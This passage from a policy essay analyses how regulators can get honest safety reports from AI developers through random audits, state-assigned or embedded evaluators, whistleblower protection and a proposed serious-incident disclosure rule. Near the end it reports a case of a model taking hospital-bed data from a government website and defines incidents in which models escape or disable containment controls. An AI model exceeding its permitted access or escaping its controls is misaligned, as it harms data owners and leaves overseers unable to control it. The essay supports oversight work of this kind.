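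This comparison could make developers less candid with officials, since a gap between the two reports would lead to questions. Developers should therefore be free to explain a gap without penalty, and should pay a fine only if their public claim was misleading when they made it.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies says that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A developer has a legitimate interest in hiding a training method from its rivals, but a much weaker claim to hide the conclusion that the method made the model more dangerous. The law could let an official or assigned auditor read the full text, reject unjustified redactions, and state publicly whether the redactions change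 the report's conclusions.

Security is a reason to limit who reads a report, but a report is useless unless someone competent reads it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about models in internal use, because the federal government is usually better equipped to judge threats to national security.

### Random checks

A regulator that cannot check every report can check a random selection. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how often to audit each kind of report when people may lie to get a benefit. The more a report benefits the person who files it, the more often the authority has to audit reports of that kind.

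Suppose a developer whose model is high-risk would save $60 million on safeguards by rating it low-risk, and $20 million by rating it medium-risk. If a check exposes the lie, the developer loses the saving and pays a fine of $240 million. Checking 20% of low-risk ratings is enough to remove the expected gain from lying, since 0.8 × 60 = 0.2 × 240. Checking about 8% of medium-risk ratings is enough. With a fine of $1 million, the regulator would have to check over 98% of low-risk ratings.

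Das and colleagues find that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the authority in their model. They also find that, under certain assumptions, the authority gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the reports, so it could announce the rates in advance. That may not hold for AI, because the model assumes many people who each have a negligible effect on the whole.

Because there are so few large developers, it makes more sense for a regulator to check randomly chosen claims than randomly chosen companies. If a system card contains five false results and each independently has a 20% chance of being checked, the regulator has a 67% chance of catching at least one. The penalty for a single false result must then be large enough to deter misreporting.

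Checking published results will not reveal what a developer left out. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with training data: it is very difficult to verify that a developer has listed everything it used. An auditor looking for omissions should start from raw records, such as a random sample of all the tasks that agents performed in a month. If the auditor finds ten serious incidents in the sample and the developer had reported eight of them, the authority can estimate that the developer reports roughly 80% of serious incidents.

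Checks can also hurt honest developers. If the regulator checks 20% of claims and wrongly finds 5% of the true claims it checks to be false, a $240 million fine costs an honest developer an average of $2.4 million per claim. Since AI tests give varying results, the regulator should respond to a mismatch with a second test before considering a fine.

### Who should choose the auditor?

California does not require developers to get audits, although the 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required third-party assessments, according to the Assembly's analysis. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but developers will still hire their own auditors.

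The condition for honest reporting applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $3 million in future profit from a developer, and a critical report has a 50% chance of losing it the contract. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If the authority detects one false audit in five, the penalty must exceed $7.5 million. The authority could instead assign the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment, which removes most of that cost.

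Developers in the United States have begun trying a third arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has started to get access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's sensible reason is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety but can let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

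| | Hired by the developer | Assigned by the state | Embedded in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Illinois from 2028 | Gujarat's reformed pollution audits | METR at Anthropic |
| Main strength | Developer can choose a specialist | A critical report does not lose the auditor a client | Can see training, records and staff, and so find omissions |
| Main weakness | Auditor needs to please the client | State may choose badly or lack qualified auditors | Company can limit or end the access |

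The evaluators' independence depends on the details of these arrangements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. This relationship appears to fall short of the letter's conditions, though that does not show that Accenture's findings will be biased. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

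Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A right of approval is more worrying than a right to redact, because a company could use it to block a critical conclusion that contains no confidential information.

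On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI signed voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access, though they plausibly meet the weaker commitment in the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI signed in September. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to reinterpret its own promise.

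The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would prevent people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make it harder to compare companies by the same standard.

Having the state assign auditors would not fully prevent capture either, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to be lenient. People move easily between organizations in this field. For example, contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi et al. have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise and are not evidence of bias, but requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they have audited would remove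 one reason to be lenient.

The best arrangement is probably to combine embedded evaluators, who can look for problems that nobody thought to ask about, with a state-assigned auditor who checks a random sample of the developer's claims and of the evaluators' work. The state could fund the audits with an annual levy of $4 million per company, which would raise $20 million to $32 million from five to eight large developers. That is a small sum for companies with billions in revenue, though it might not be enough to hire all the skilled people needed. None of these arrangements has been running at AI developers long enough to show whether it makes their reports more accurate.

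### Employees and evaluators

Employees can raise the chance of discovery more cheaply than any audit. Suppose ten people know about a hidden incident and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, so the chance that at least one reports it is 26%. If better protection for whistleblowers doubles each person's chance to 6%, the chance of at least one report rises to 46%.

California's whistleblower protections do not mention outside evaluators, a gap that matters more now that evaluators are entering the companies. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its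 rules on accessing and handling sensitive information.

The public evidence does not settle who is right, but a clear rule would help either way. Lawmakers could protect any employee or contractor who gives safety information to an approved auditor or embedded evaluator through a secure channel. The company could still discipline anyone who sent its secrets to a competitor. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so auditors should look for independent evidence before acting on them.

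### A rule for a serious incident

The following rule combines these ideas. It applies when a model, released or not, enters an outside system or takes data without permission, or escapes or disables the controls meant to contain it. It also applies when someone copies a model's weights without permission. The rule applies even if nobody is injured, and the developer does not have to decide whether the model was deceptive.

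| Time after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | What the developer must do | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Warn anyone whose system or data the incident affected | Those affected |
| 72 hours | Name the model, what it reached and whether the incident is continuing | State authority |
| 30 days | Explain how the model got out, how long detection took, whether there were earlier signs and what has changed; hand over the records | State authority and an auditor it assigns |
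| 30 days | Announce that a serious incident occurred, without names or technical details | Public |
| 90 days | Publish a full account, with the auditor's opinion on any redactions | Public |

The authority could extend the last deadline if a security hole remained open. OpenAI discovered on 13 August 2026 that one of its models had taken hospital-bed data from a government website. Under this rule, it would have had to notify the state by 16 August and tell the public by 12 September that an incident had occurred. It disclosed the case on 15 October, which would have met the 90-day deadline for the full account. But these deadlines would not have shortened the 57 days OpenAI took to notice the incident, so the rule also needs a duty to monitor.

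Suppose the fine for hiding an incident is 1% of turnover, or $400 million for the developer with a turnover of $40 billion. As before, disclosure costs the developer $50 million in lost business and lawsuits, and discovery after hiding costs it $150 million on top of the fine. At a 20% chance of discovery, hiding costs 0.2 × (400 + 150) = $110 million on average. If the developer reported the incident and the authority fined it $40 million for careless containment, reporting would cost $90 million, which is still less than hiding.

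If the chance of discovery is only 10%, hiding an incident costs the developer $55 million on average, so the authority would have to cut the fine for prompt reporters from $40 million to $5 million or less. If the chance is below about 9%, the developer gains by hiding the incident even if prompt reporters pay no fine, so the authority would have to raise the penalty for hiding or get better at finding incidents itself.
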